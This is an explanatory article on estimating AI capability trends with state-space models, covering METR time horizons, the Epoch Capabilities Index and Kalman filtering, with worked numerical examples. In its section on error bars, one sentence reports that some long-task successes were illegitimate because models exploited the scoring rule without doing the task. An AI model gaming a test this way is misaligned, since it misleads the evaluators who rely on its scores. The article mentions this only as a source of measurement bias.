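# Filtered, smoothed and most-likely-path estimates of AI capability trends

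## What a capability tracker estimates

A capability tracker is a published series that follows how capable AI systems are over time. Nobody can observe capability directly, so trackers work from results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Those results are noisy, arrive irregularly as companies release models, and sometimes change after publication, so a tracker has to estimate capability with a statistical model. Navigators face the same problem when they work out a vehicle's position from imprecise satellite fixes, and their standard methods produce three kinds of estimate. The filtered estimate of capability at a given date uses only the data up to that date. The smoothed estimate also uses later data. The most likely path is the history of capability over the whole period that is most probable given all the data.

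The choice between filtered, smoothed and most-likely-path estimates starts to matter when a new model scores above or below the trend. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that it could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this was double the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test suite, which left little evidence of its upper limit. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the same model was on the trend or slightly below it when the measure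 required 80% success instead of 50%.

From a score like that, a tracker has to estimate what capability is now, what it was last year and whether the pace has changed. The answers depend on one another. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up comes from a low baseline.

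### The time horizon and the ECI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against human task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon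 doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark jointly, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI compares this to rating both players and puzzles in chess. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.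 By Epoch AI's estimate, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

The two indicators can give different impressions of the same model. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of around sixteen hours, which alarmed many readers. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers more than software.

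### A model, a frontier or a service

A tracker has to define what it is tracking before it chooses an estimate. A released model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds) does not change, so its capability is a single unknown number, and new results only refine the estimate of it. If two equally noisy tests put such a model first at 150 and then at 154, and nothing else is known about it, the best estimate is 152 for both dates, and treating the difference as a 4-point rise would be wrong. When METR (2026) moved to a new suite of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 unchanged models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

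The frontier, by contrast, rises in steps over time, because it is the highest capability among models released up to a given date. Ho and colleagues trace it through the models that set a record on release. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, the frontier rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 161.1 and did not raise the frontier, at least going by the central scores.

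The estimate can also depend on which models are counted. Companies have models they have not released, and METR's report on Anthropic included some of these. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are added, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. The frontier of public models and the frontier of all existing models are different quantities, so a tracker that switches between them midway will show changes of pace caused by the switch.

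The capability of a deployed service can also change over time, because a company may replace the model behind a name. Epoch AI lists dated versions separately. GPT-4 scores 126.2 in its March 2023 version and 121.9 in its June 2023 version. Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated between March and June 2025, score 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8 in chronological order. The 90% intervals overlap within each family, so these scores are weak evidence that capability rose or fell.

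A service may answer with more than one model. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or refuses them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score, meant to isolate Fable 5, and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The difference is not negligible, since Artificial Analysis (2026) counted refusals and fallbacks on 9% of the tasks in one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The pure score applies to a model with fixed weights, while the practical score applies to a service. Tracking a service properly requires repeated testing. The website AI Stupid Level runs coding tests every four hours and reasoning tests daily. Whether or not its scores are reliable, this produces a much denser series than a frontier of occasional releases can provide.

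### The state-space model

The unobserved quantity that a tracker follows is the latent state, written xₜ for its value at date t. Here it is a capability level. An indicator, yₜ, is an observed, noisy measurement of that state, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon. A state-space model links them with two equations:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + wₜ

yₜ = h(xₜ) + vₜ

The first equation describes how the state moves. The function f gives the expected state at the next date; in the simplest case, it adds a constant amount of growth, the drift, to the previous state. The term wₜ is process noise, the random movement of the latent state between dates, with variance q per unit of time. It covers events such as a laboratory finding a better training method or a planned release slipping by a quarter. The second equation describes how the indicator depends on the state. For an ECI score, h can return the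 state itself, but for a raw benchmark score it has to be a curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The term vₜ is measurement noise, the random error in the indicator, with variance r. It arises, for example, when a test suite happens to favor one model.

Process noise (w) changes capability itself and carries into later states, while measurement noise (v) affects only one reading. The 12-hour reading for Claude Opus 4.6 could reflect a large w, a large v or some of each, and one reading is not enough to separate them. Readings from the following months can partly separate them, because a real jump in capability should persist. Most of the disagreement between filtered and smoothed estimates arises because only the smoothed estimates use these later readings.

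In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) use state-space models to infer players' skill, a quantity similar to AI capability, from match results. They define these models generally, without requiring particular equations. The model has a state that nobody observes directly. Its next value depends on the past only through its present value, and each observation depends only on the state at that time. When the state can take only a finite number of values, they call the model a hidden Markov model. That version suits a trend with discrete regimes, such as "slow progress" and "fast progress".

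### The three estimates

The conditional distribution p(a | b) gives the probability of each value of a once b is known. When a is the unknown state and b is the data, this distribution is called the posterior. Suppose that before a test a tracker gives a model's ECI a probability of 0.4 of being 150, 0.4 of being 155 and 0.2 of being 160. The model then gets a result that would have had a probability of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 under those three values. Multiplying each value's initial probability by the probability of the result under that value gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum of 0.40 gives the posterior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The posterior's mode, the most probable value, is 150. Its mean, the average weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 150 + 0.3 × 155 + 0.1 × 160 = 152.5. The mean and mode are equal for a Gaussian distribution (a symmetric bell curve) but differ for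 a lopsided posterior like this one, so a tracker should specify which it reports.

Now let the data run from date 1 to a last date n.

- The filtered estimate at date t comes from p(xₜ | y₁, …, yₜ), the posterior for the state at t given the data up to t.
- The smoothed estimate at date t comes from p(xₜ | y₁, …, yₙ), the posterior for the same state given all the data.
- The most likely path is the sequence x₁, …, xₙ that maximises p(x₁, …, xₙ | y₁, …, yₙ), the posterior for the whole history given all the data.

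Duffield and colleagues define all three of these posteriors. Filtering and smoothing each give a distribution for one date, from which a tracker can report a mean and an interval around it. The most likely path is the mode over entire histories, which is the history with the highest probability (or probability density, if states are continuous), and it comes without an interval. Posterior decoding instead chooses the most probable state at each date separately, given all the data, and can produce a different sequence.

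Five of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data make a simple timeline. Suppose a tracker estimates the frontier as it stood in November 2025.

| | o3, Apr 2025 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 147.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 158.6 | 162.5 |
| Filtered estimate for Nov 2025 | used | used | used | not used | not used |
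| Smoothed estimate for Nov 2025 | used | used | used | used | used |
| Most likely path, Apr 2025 to Jun 2026 | used | used | used | used | used |

The filtered estimate for November 2025 uses only the first three scores, ending with Gemini 3 Pro's. The smoothed estimate also uses the two high scores from 2026, which make it more plausible that the frontier in November was already somewhat higher than the first three suggested. The most likely path uses the same five scores as the smoothed estimate, but its levels for all five dates are chosen together. The filtered and smoothed estimates differ only for dates before June 2026, the last date, because no data exist after it.

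Even that difference matters little for a single model with fixed weights, because the state is the same at every date. The smoothed estimate for any date therefore equals the latest filtered estimate, and the most likely path is a flat line at the mode of the latest posterior.

### What METR and Epoch AI publish

METR and Epoch AI each publish a score for each model and then fit a curve through the scores, but neither publishes a state-space estimate. Kwa and colleagues regress the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and find that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The model behind the ECI has no time variable, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the fit assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date. Epoch AI adds the trend afterwards, as a straight line through the record-setting models. For reasoning models, which work through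 a problem at length before answering, the line rises by 14 points a year from September 2024. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI fits several candidate curves and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit.

A straight line of this kind is equivalent to a state-space model with constant drift and no process noise (q = 0). It treats every departure of a score from the line as scatter, so a run of high scores can raise today's estimate only by tilting or lifting the whole line, back to the first model. A filter would start from a prediction based on earlier results and move part of the way towards the new score, by an amount that depends on q and r. The difference between the two methods matters more when a score lands far from the line. It made little practical difference in June 2026, because Epoch AI's line stood at 162.0 on the day Claude Fable 5 came out with 162.5.

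## From benchmark results to a model with noise and movement

Before we can estimate anything with the state-space model, we have to choose the function h and the noise variance r in the measurement equation, and the drift and the process-noise variance q in the movement equation. Epoch AI and METR have already done much of the work on the measurement equation, and both use the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 12% at z = −2, 50% at z = 0 and 88% at z = 2.

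### The ECI equation

In the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues write the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope is high when the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

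Because the curve flattens near 100%, an easy benchmark can't separate strong models. On the scale of the original paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 1.5 and slope 4, GPT-4 would score 60%, GPT-5 would score 99.0%, and a model one more year ahead would score 99.9%. The flattening also makes capability estimates noisier as models approach the ceiling, even if the benchmark's scores are as repeatable as before. An error of one percentage point in a score near 50% shifts the capability estimate by 0.01, while the same error near 99% shifts it by 0.25, or almost half a year of frontier progress.

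Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimise the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores (least squares), plus a small penalty on large values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

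A tracker can put raw benchmark scores into a state-space model, with this curve as h, or it can use each model's finished ECI score as the indicator. The second option is simpler, but it needs a value of r for each score. The error bars in the original paper show how far a model's capability can move before the loss, the quantity that the fit minimises, rises by 5%. That distance doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so it doesn't supply r. The 90% intervals that Epoch AI now publishes are easier to convert into a variance.

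### METR's two stages

METR first fits a separate curve for each AI model. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula as

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% time horizon (not the measurement function above), and β is the steepness of the curve. The data come from about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. Tasks in large families get less weight, so that twenty variants of one exercise don't dominate the result. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a tenth when β = 0.6.

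Fitting a logistic curve can lower a model's estimated horizon even when its results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks force the curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models dropped by up to 35%.

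The second stage fits a trend line through the log horizons by ordinary regression, so a horizon with a wide interval counts as much as one with a narrow interval. A state-space model can keep the first stage and replace the trend line with a moving state, treating each log horizon as an indicator with its own r. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* instead merges the two stages into one Bayesian model, in which the ability of AI models follows a curve over time. Its straight-line version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own, although three other curve shapes fit the past data about equally well.

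### What the error bars cover and miss

METR's intervals come from a bootstrap. METR draws task families at random from its suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, often a factor of two in either direction. These intervals are based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours, the range that the frontier crossed in 2025.

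METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, but the models all attempt largely the same tasks. A long task that is unusually easy for AI raises the measured horizon of every model that solves it. The simplest state-space model assumes that each reading has its own independent error, and METR's change of suite in January 2026 is evidence against that assumption. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. A shared error can therefore distort estimates of the pace of progress as well as its level.

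The testing software also affects the measured horizon. METR ran five models on the same tasks under its old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes under the old software and 164 under the new, while o3 went from 94 minutes to 78. These gaps are well inside the published intervals, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software. Scoring errors are harder to dismiss because they bias the results in one direction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) cites a review of runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. At least 16% were illegitimate, for instance because the model had exploited the scoring rule without doing the task.

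I would expect the human times to matter most of all for the strongest models, 

because METR treats them as exact and has measured few of the long ones. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates. By METR's analysis, 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. In a noisy list, the longest entries tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. A simulation suggested that correcting for this would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also takes the human times as known, and warns that its intervals are too narrow for that reason.

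A bootstrap also can't make up for the suite's lack of tasks longer than 30 hours. Without them, the upper part of a strong model's curve depends on the assumed shape. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and the problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

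Saturated benchmarks may still hold some information in the transcripts, which record how a model solved each task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past releases. The researchers used only correct solutions to tasks that the best earlier models had all solved, and had a language model compare these solutions in pairs. From the comparisons they predicted how newer models would do on harder tasks. The squared error was about a fifth of the error from assigning every new model the average capability of the earlier ones. However, judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which makes the method a poor way to detect a change of pace.

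### One capability or several

The ECI equation represents each model's capability with a single number, and its errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A tracker with a single latent state would have to treat this specialisation as measurement noise, even though it recurs across Claude models.

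Ignoring measurement noise causes a different problem, overfitting. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared two common ways of extracting capabilities from benchmark scores. Methods borrowed from psychology allow for measurement error but leave out model size, and the capability they extract is often just a proxy for size. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, leave out measurement error and overfit the observed benchmarks. In Kearns's combined model, size influences capability, and capability influences scores with some measurement error. This model predicted results on benchmarks not used in the fit better than the scaling-law method did. It has the same two-part structure as a state-space model, with size in place of time.

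In September 2026 researchers published a Bayesian version of the ECI that gives each model four abilities, which they labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and legacy question answering. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of a model's abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty goes through the logistic curve. The researchers also included groups of humans as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

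The data were thin for such a model, with scores filling only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores per test-taker, compared with about 19% in Ho and colleagues' table. Many combinations of abilities and weights fitted equally well, and repeated runs disagreed about what the four axes were. The researchers therefore added two assumptions, or priors. A hard prior required that, for example, experts be at least as good as generalists on every skill. A soft prior, which the data could override, made each release in a model family likely to improve on the one before, and by more after a longer gap. All ten runs then agreed on the axes but still split between two solutions, with four runs placing the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis from the other six.

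Both solutions described the scores equally well, and their results for frontier models hardly differed. But their forecast dates for when AI would pass the human groups differed by months to years. A single average with a single variance would be misleading, because it would describe a position between the two solutions that matches neither.

The soft prior is already a movement model. It builds growth over time into the scores, so a tracker that estimated drift from those scores would partly recover the growth that the prior assumed. The effect is strongest where data are missing. No frontier model has been run on the old tests that define the question-answering axis, so the positions of recent models on that axis come from the prior. The original ECI is a safer input for a separate movement model because it was fitted without release dates.

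### Five ways for capability to move

The movement equation can take several forms. In the table, Δ is the number of days between two dates, d is the drift per day, and w is process noise with variance q × Δ.

| Movement model | State at the next date | Assumption about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Constant state | x | Nothing changes |
| Random walk | x + w | Changes are as likely to be down as up |
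| Random walk with drift | x + d × Δ + w | The expected pace is fixed, but progress is uneven |
| Wandering slope | x + d × Δ + w, and d itself takes a random walk | The pace changes gradually |
| Switching regimes | x + d × Δ + w, with a slow and a fast value of d | The pace is steady for long periods, then jumps |

The constant state is right for a released model with fixed weights. A plain random walk could suit a deployed service whose capability may rise or fall when the company updates it. The random walk describes the frontier badly because its best forecast is always today's level, so the next record would nearly always be higher than expected.

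Adding drift fixes that bias and implies that shocks are permanent. If a laboratory finds a better training method and the frontier jumps by half a doubling, the model predicts that the usual growth will continue from the higher level. A straight-line trend with scatter around it implies that the frontier will fall back to the old line or stay flat until the line catches up. Permanent shocks seem more plausible for a discovery that other companies can copy.

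If the slope can vary randomly over time, the tracker has to estimate two unobserved quantities, the level of capability and its rate of growth. A high score could come from measurement noise, a one-off jump in capability, or faster growth from now on, and only faster growth would change the long-run outlook much. Telling these apart takes many more scores than the simpler models need.

In a regime-switching model, the pace changes abruptly. The tracker sets a slow drift, a fast drift and a probability of moving from one regime to the other. If the chance of leaving a regime is 5% a month, the regime lasts 20 months on average. Suppose the slow regime doubles the time horizon every 131 days, the fast one doubles it in half that time, and the probability of currently being in the fast regime is 0.3. If the regime doesn't change, expected growth over the next 131 days is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3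 × 2 = 1.3 doublings. This figure averages two quite different outcomes, 1 expected doubling in the slow regime and 2 in the fast one.

METR's review of Anthropic could fit either of the last two models. According to Infobae, progress on the company's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Splitting the data at a single date fits a two-regime model. But METR also attributed about 80% of the speed-up, with a lot of uncertainty, to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, which has presumably grown gradually. A wandering slope would then describe the cause better, even if a two-regime model is easier to fit.

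All five models also depend on the scale. A constant drift in the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth in the horizon itself, so a tracker that used the horizon in minutes instead of its logarithm would show acceleration in the same data.

### The running example

Five 2025 models from METR's table for Time Horizon 1.1, its January 2026 suite, are enough to work through every method by hand. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon is a convenient scale because an increase of one unit is one doubling.

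| Model | Day | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | log₂ horizon | Standard deviation | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 (32–106) | 5.91 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| o3 | 51 | 121 (74–201) | 6.92 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 101 (58–170) | 6.66 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 (117–480) | 7.74 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 (170–729) | 8.32 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

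Day 0 is the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the gaps between releases are 51, 36, 77 and 109 days. A 95% interval of a Gaussian distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so dividing the width of each published interval by 3.92 gives the standard deviation. GPT-5's interval is log₂(480/117) = 2.04 doublings wide, which gives a standard deviation of 2.04/3.92 = 0.52 doublings. This calculation treats the interval as symmetric, although it extends 1.17 doublings above the central value and 0.87 below it.

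The latent state is the underlying level of the frontier, and each horizon is a noisy measurement of it. Claude Opus 4 scored below o3 and may really have been weaker, in which case the example wrongly counts the gap as measurement noise. Leaving it out would be worse, because a series of only record scores favors models that got lucky.

The movement model is a random walk with a drift of one doubling per 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023. That estimate draws on these five models, so the drift isn't independent of the data. The variance q is 0.0009 per day, a value assumed for illustration. Together, the drift and q imply growth of 2.8 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A true frontier can't fall, but this simple Gaussian model gives the state a 6% chance of falling over the 36 days between o3 and Claude Opus 4.

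Two features of the data limit what the example can show:

- The errors are shared across models, because the models took largely the same tests. A shared error partly cancels when comparing two models, so the growth between them is less noisy than the table implies. It doesn't average out of the level, however many models METR tests.
- In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, or 0.32 doublings, the equivalent of 42 days of drift. The pace barely changed, since Metavert gives the doubling time after the correction as about 129 days.

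### Estimating drift, q and r

Process noise and measurement noise leave different patterns in a series. With equally spaced readings, the change from one reading to the next is the drift plus the new process noise and the new measurement error, minus the old measurement error. The variance of this change is q + 2r, where q is the variance of the process noise over one interval and r is the variance of the measurement error. Two neighbouring changes share a measurement error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −r. An unusually large rise followed by an unusually small one therefore points to measurement noise. Process noise alone would leave neighbouring changes uncorrelated.

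In the running example, the changes minus the expected drift are +0.62, −0.54, +0.50 and −0.25 doublings. The signs alternate, as they would if measurement noise dominated. The squares of these four values sum to 0.98. Based on the published intervals, measurement noise alone would give an average sum of 1.62, so these five readings show no sign of process noise.

The usual way to estimate the settings uses one-step prediction errors. For each new reading, the tracker predicts the value from earlier readings and records the error e and the variance S that it expected the error to have. It then looks for the settings with the highest log-likelihood, which is

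−½ × the sum over readings of [ln(2πS) + e²/S]

The first term lowers the score for needlessly vague predictions, and the second lowers it for errors that are large relative to the expected variance. For o3, the prediction is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5.91 plus 0.39 of drift, or 6.30. The actual value was 6.92, so the error e is 0.62. The expected variance S is the sum of 0.19 from the first reading, 0.05 from 51 days of process noise and 0.14 from the new reading, or 0.38. This gives a standard deviation of 0.61, so o3 was about one standard deviation above the prediction.

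Expectation-maximisation, or EM, searches for the same settings by alternating between two steps. Starting from a guess, the tracker computes smoothed estimates of all the states, then updates the settings as if those estimates were data. The new drift is the total smoothed growth divided by the total time. To get the new q, the tracker divides each squared departure from that drift by the length of its gap, then averages the results. The new r is the average squared distance between readings and smoothed states. Both averages must also allow for the uncertainty of the states, or the noise estimates will be too small. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the method can be slow when the best q is near zero, and if q starts at exactly zero it stays there.

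METR's intervals already give r, so only the drift and q remain to be estimated, but five readings are far too few for that. The horizons in the example doubled every 113 days on average between the first and last readings. Given the assumed noise, though, a 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about 67 to 370 days, so the example takes its drift from a longer series.

The estimate of q is even less reliable. Over all four predictions in the example, the data are 1.4 times as probable with q = 0 as with q = 0.0009, and the likelihood is highest at exactly zero. This is weak evidence that progress is perfectly steady. Because a variance can't be negative, the best fit is q = 0 whenever the prediction errors happen to be smaller than measurement noise alone would produce. If the true q were 0.0009, series with these gaps and measurement errors would still give an estimate of zero about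 half the time. Measurement errors shared across models make this worse, because the changes between models are then less noisy than the published intervals imply.

Statisticians call this the pile-up problem, because the estimates from many short series pile up at zero. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson studied it in 1998 with data on American economic growth. Maximum likelihood gave a variance of zero, which implied that trend growth had not changed since the Second World War. They developed estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low, and the upper range of these implied that annual trend growth had fallen by 0.9 percentage points since the 1950s. A capability tracker that accepted q = 0 would likewise treat the drift as fixed, so each new score would move its estimate less than the one before, and a real change in the rate of progress would take a long time to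 show up. It is safer to choose a plausible q using evidence from outside the series, or to use a prior that keeps it above zero, and to report how the results change under other values.

### Checking the fit

If the settings are right, each prediction error divided by its expected standard deviation should behave like an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. A run of positive errors suggests that the drift is too low, or that q is too small and the estimate lags. Errors that keep changing sign suggest that q is too large, so the estimate moves too far in response to noise and then reverses.

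With q = 0.0009, the four scaled errors in the example are about 1.0, −0.6, 0.5 and −0.1. Their signs alternate, which is consistent with the likelihood peaking at q = 0. But the signs of four independent errors would alternate one time in eight by chance, so this is little reason to reject q = 0.0009.

Interval coverage is the other common check. About 95% of new readings should fall inside the 95% intervals that the tracker predicted for them. All four do in the example, but this would happen 41% of the time even if the true coverage were only 80%. The four-axis version of the ECI had many more scores to test, and they landed near the middle of their predicted ranges too often, so its intervals were too wide.

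## Filtering: the estimate from results so far

A filter processes the readings in date order and carries forward only two numbers, its current estimate and the variance of that estimate. It updates both with each new reading, which can then be discarded. Rudolf Kalman published the standard version in 1960, for a state that moves linearly with Gaussian noise, and NASA used it to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. With a single latent state, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

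### Predict, compare, correct

Let m be the current estimate and V its variance. The next reading, y, arrives Δ days later with measurement variance r. The drift d and process-noise variance q are per day. *The Kalman Filter*, an online textbook chapter, gives the formulas for a model without drift, and adding drift changes only the first line.

1. Predict the state: predicted state = m + d × Δ, with variance P = V + q × Δ
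2. Compare the prediction with the reading: e = y − predicted state
3. Correct the prediction: new m = predicted state + K × e, where K = P / (P + r)
4. Update the variance: new V = (1 − K) × P

K is the gain, the share of the surprise e that the filter adds to its estimate. The error after the correction is (1 − K) times the error in the prediction plus K times the error in the reading, so its variance is (1 − K)²P + K²r. The filter uses K = P / (P + r) because this minimizes the variance. If the prediction and the reading have equal variances, K is one half. The new m is the mean of the posterior if all the noise is Gaussian, and otherwise it is still the best estimate that a weighted average of the readings can give.

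The gain and the variance depend on the dates and on r, but not on the readings' values. A tracker can therefore calculate in advance how much a planned test would narrow its estimate. The drawback is that five readings that disagree wildly give the same stated variance as five that agree.

### The five models of 2025

In the running example, the filter starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reading. For o3, the prediction on the log₂ scale is 6.30, with a variance of 0.240, and the reading is 0.62 higher. The gain is 0.240 / (0.240 + 0.135) = 0.64. The estimate rises by 0.64 × 0.62 = 0.40 to 6.69, which is 104 minutes, and its variance falls to 0.087.

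The table repeats these steps for the other models, converted back to minutes.

| Model | Reading | Prediction | Gain | Filtered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | – | – | 60 | 33–109 |
| o3 | 121 | 79 | 0.64 | 104 | 69–154 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 125 | 0.43 | 114 | 80–163 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 172 | 0.34 | 185 | 123–278 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 329 | 0.40 | 325 | 206–515 |

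The estimate rose after Claude Opus 4's reading, even though that reading was lower than both o3's and the previous estimate of 104 minutes. This is because the filter compares the reading with the prediction of 125 minutes, which already includes 36 days of expected growth. The expected growth was 0.27 doublings, and the low reading reduced it by 0.13, so the estimate grew at about half its usual pace. Only a reading below about 81 minutes would have lowered the estimate.

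The gain falls at first because the estimate becomes more certain with each reading. It drops to 0.34 for GPT-5, whose interval is wide. It then rises to 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, despite a slightly wider interval, because 109 days of process noise had made the prediction less certain. Better tests also raise the gain. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the earlier task suite had fewer long tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. With that interval, the gain would have been 0.19.

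The same arithmetic applies to the 12-hour reading for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The filter's prediction for February 2026, when the model was released, was about 8 hours. Because the interval is so wide, the gain is only 0.17, and the filtered estimate is about 8.5 hours. This estimate is rough, since it skips GPT-5.2 and mixes readings from before and after METR's March correction. Still, a filter with these settings would have treated most of the apparent leap as measurement noise.

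### The steady gain and the lag

When readings arrive at equal intervals with equal noise, the gain settles at a constant value. To find it, let q now stand for the process-noise variance per step. The variance after a correction is (1 − K)P = Pr / (P + r), and the next step adds q. In the steady state this must give P again:

P = Pr / (P + r) + q

Multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0, so

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2 and K = P / (P + r)

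Only the ratio q/r affects the gain.

| q/r | Steady gain K | Lag without drift, in steps of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.6 |

Without drift, a filter with a steady gain is an exponentially weighted average. The newest reading has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), then K(1 − K)², and so on. At K = 0.27, the last five readings have 79% of the weight. As QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts, Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that people forecast their income this way, on the grounds that it seemed plausible. In 1960 John Muth showed that such forecasts are optimal for a random walk observed with noise.

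The last column of the table shows how far the estimate lags when the model leaves out drift and capability grows steadily. Suppose the estimate trails the true state by L, and the state grows by g before the next reading. The gap widens to L + g, and the correction closes a share K of it on average. The lag stops changing when (1 − K)(L + g) = L, which gives L = g(1 − K)/K. Further readings don't reduce this lag, because each correction only offsets the growth since the previous reading.

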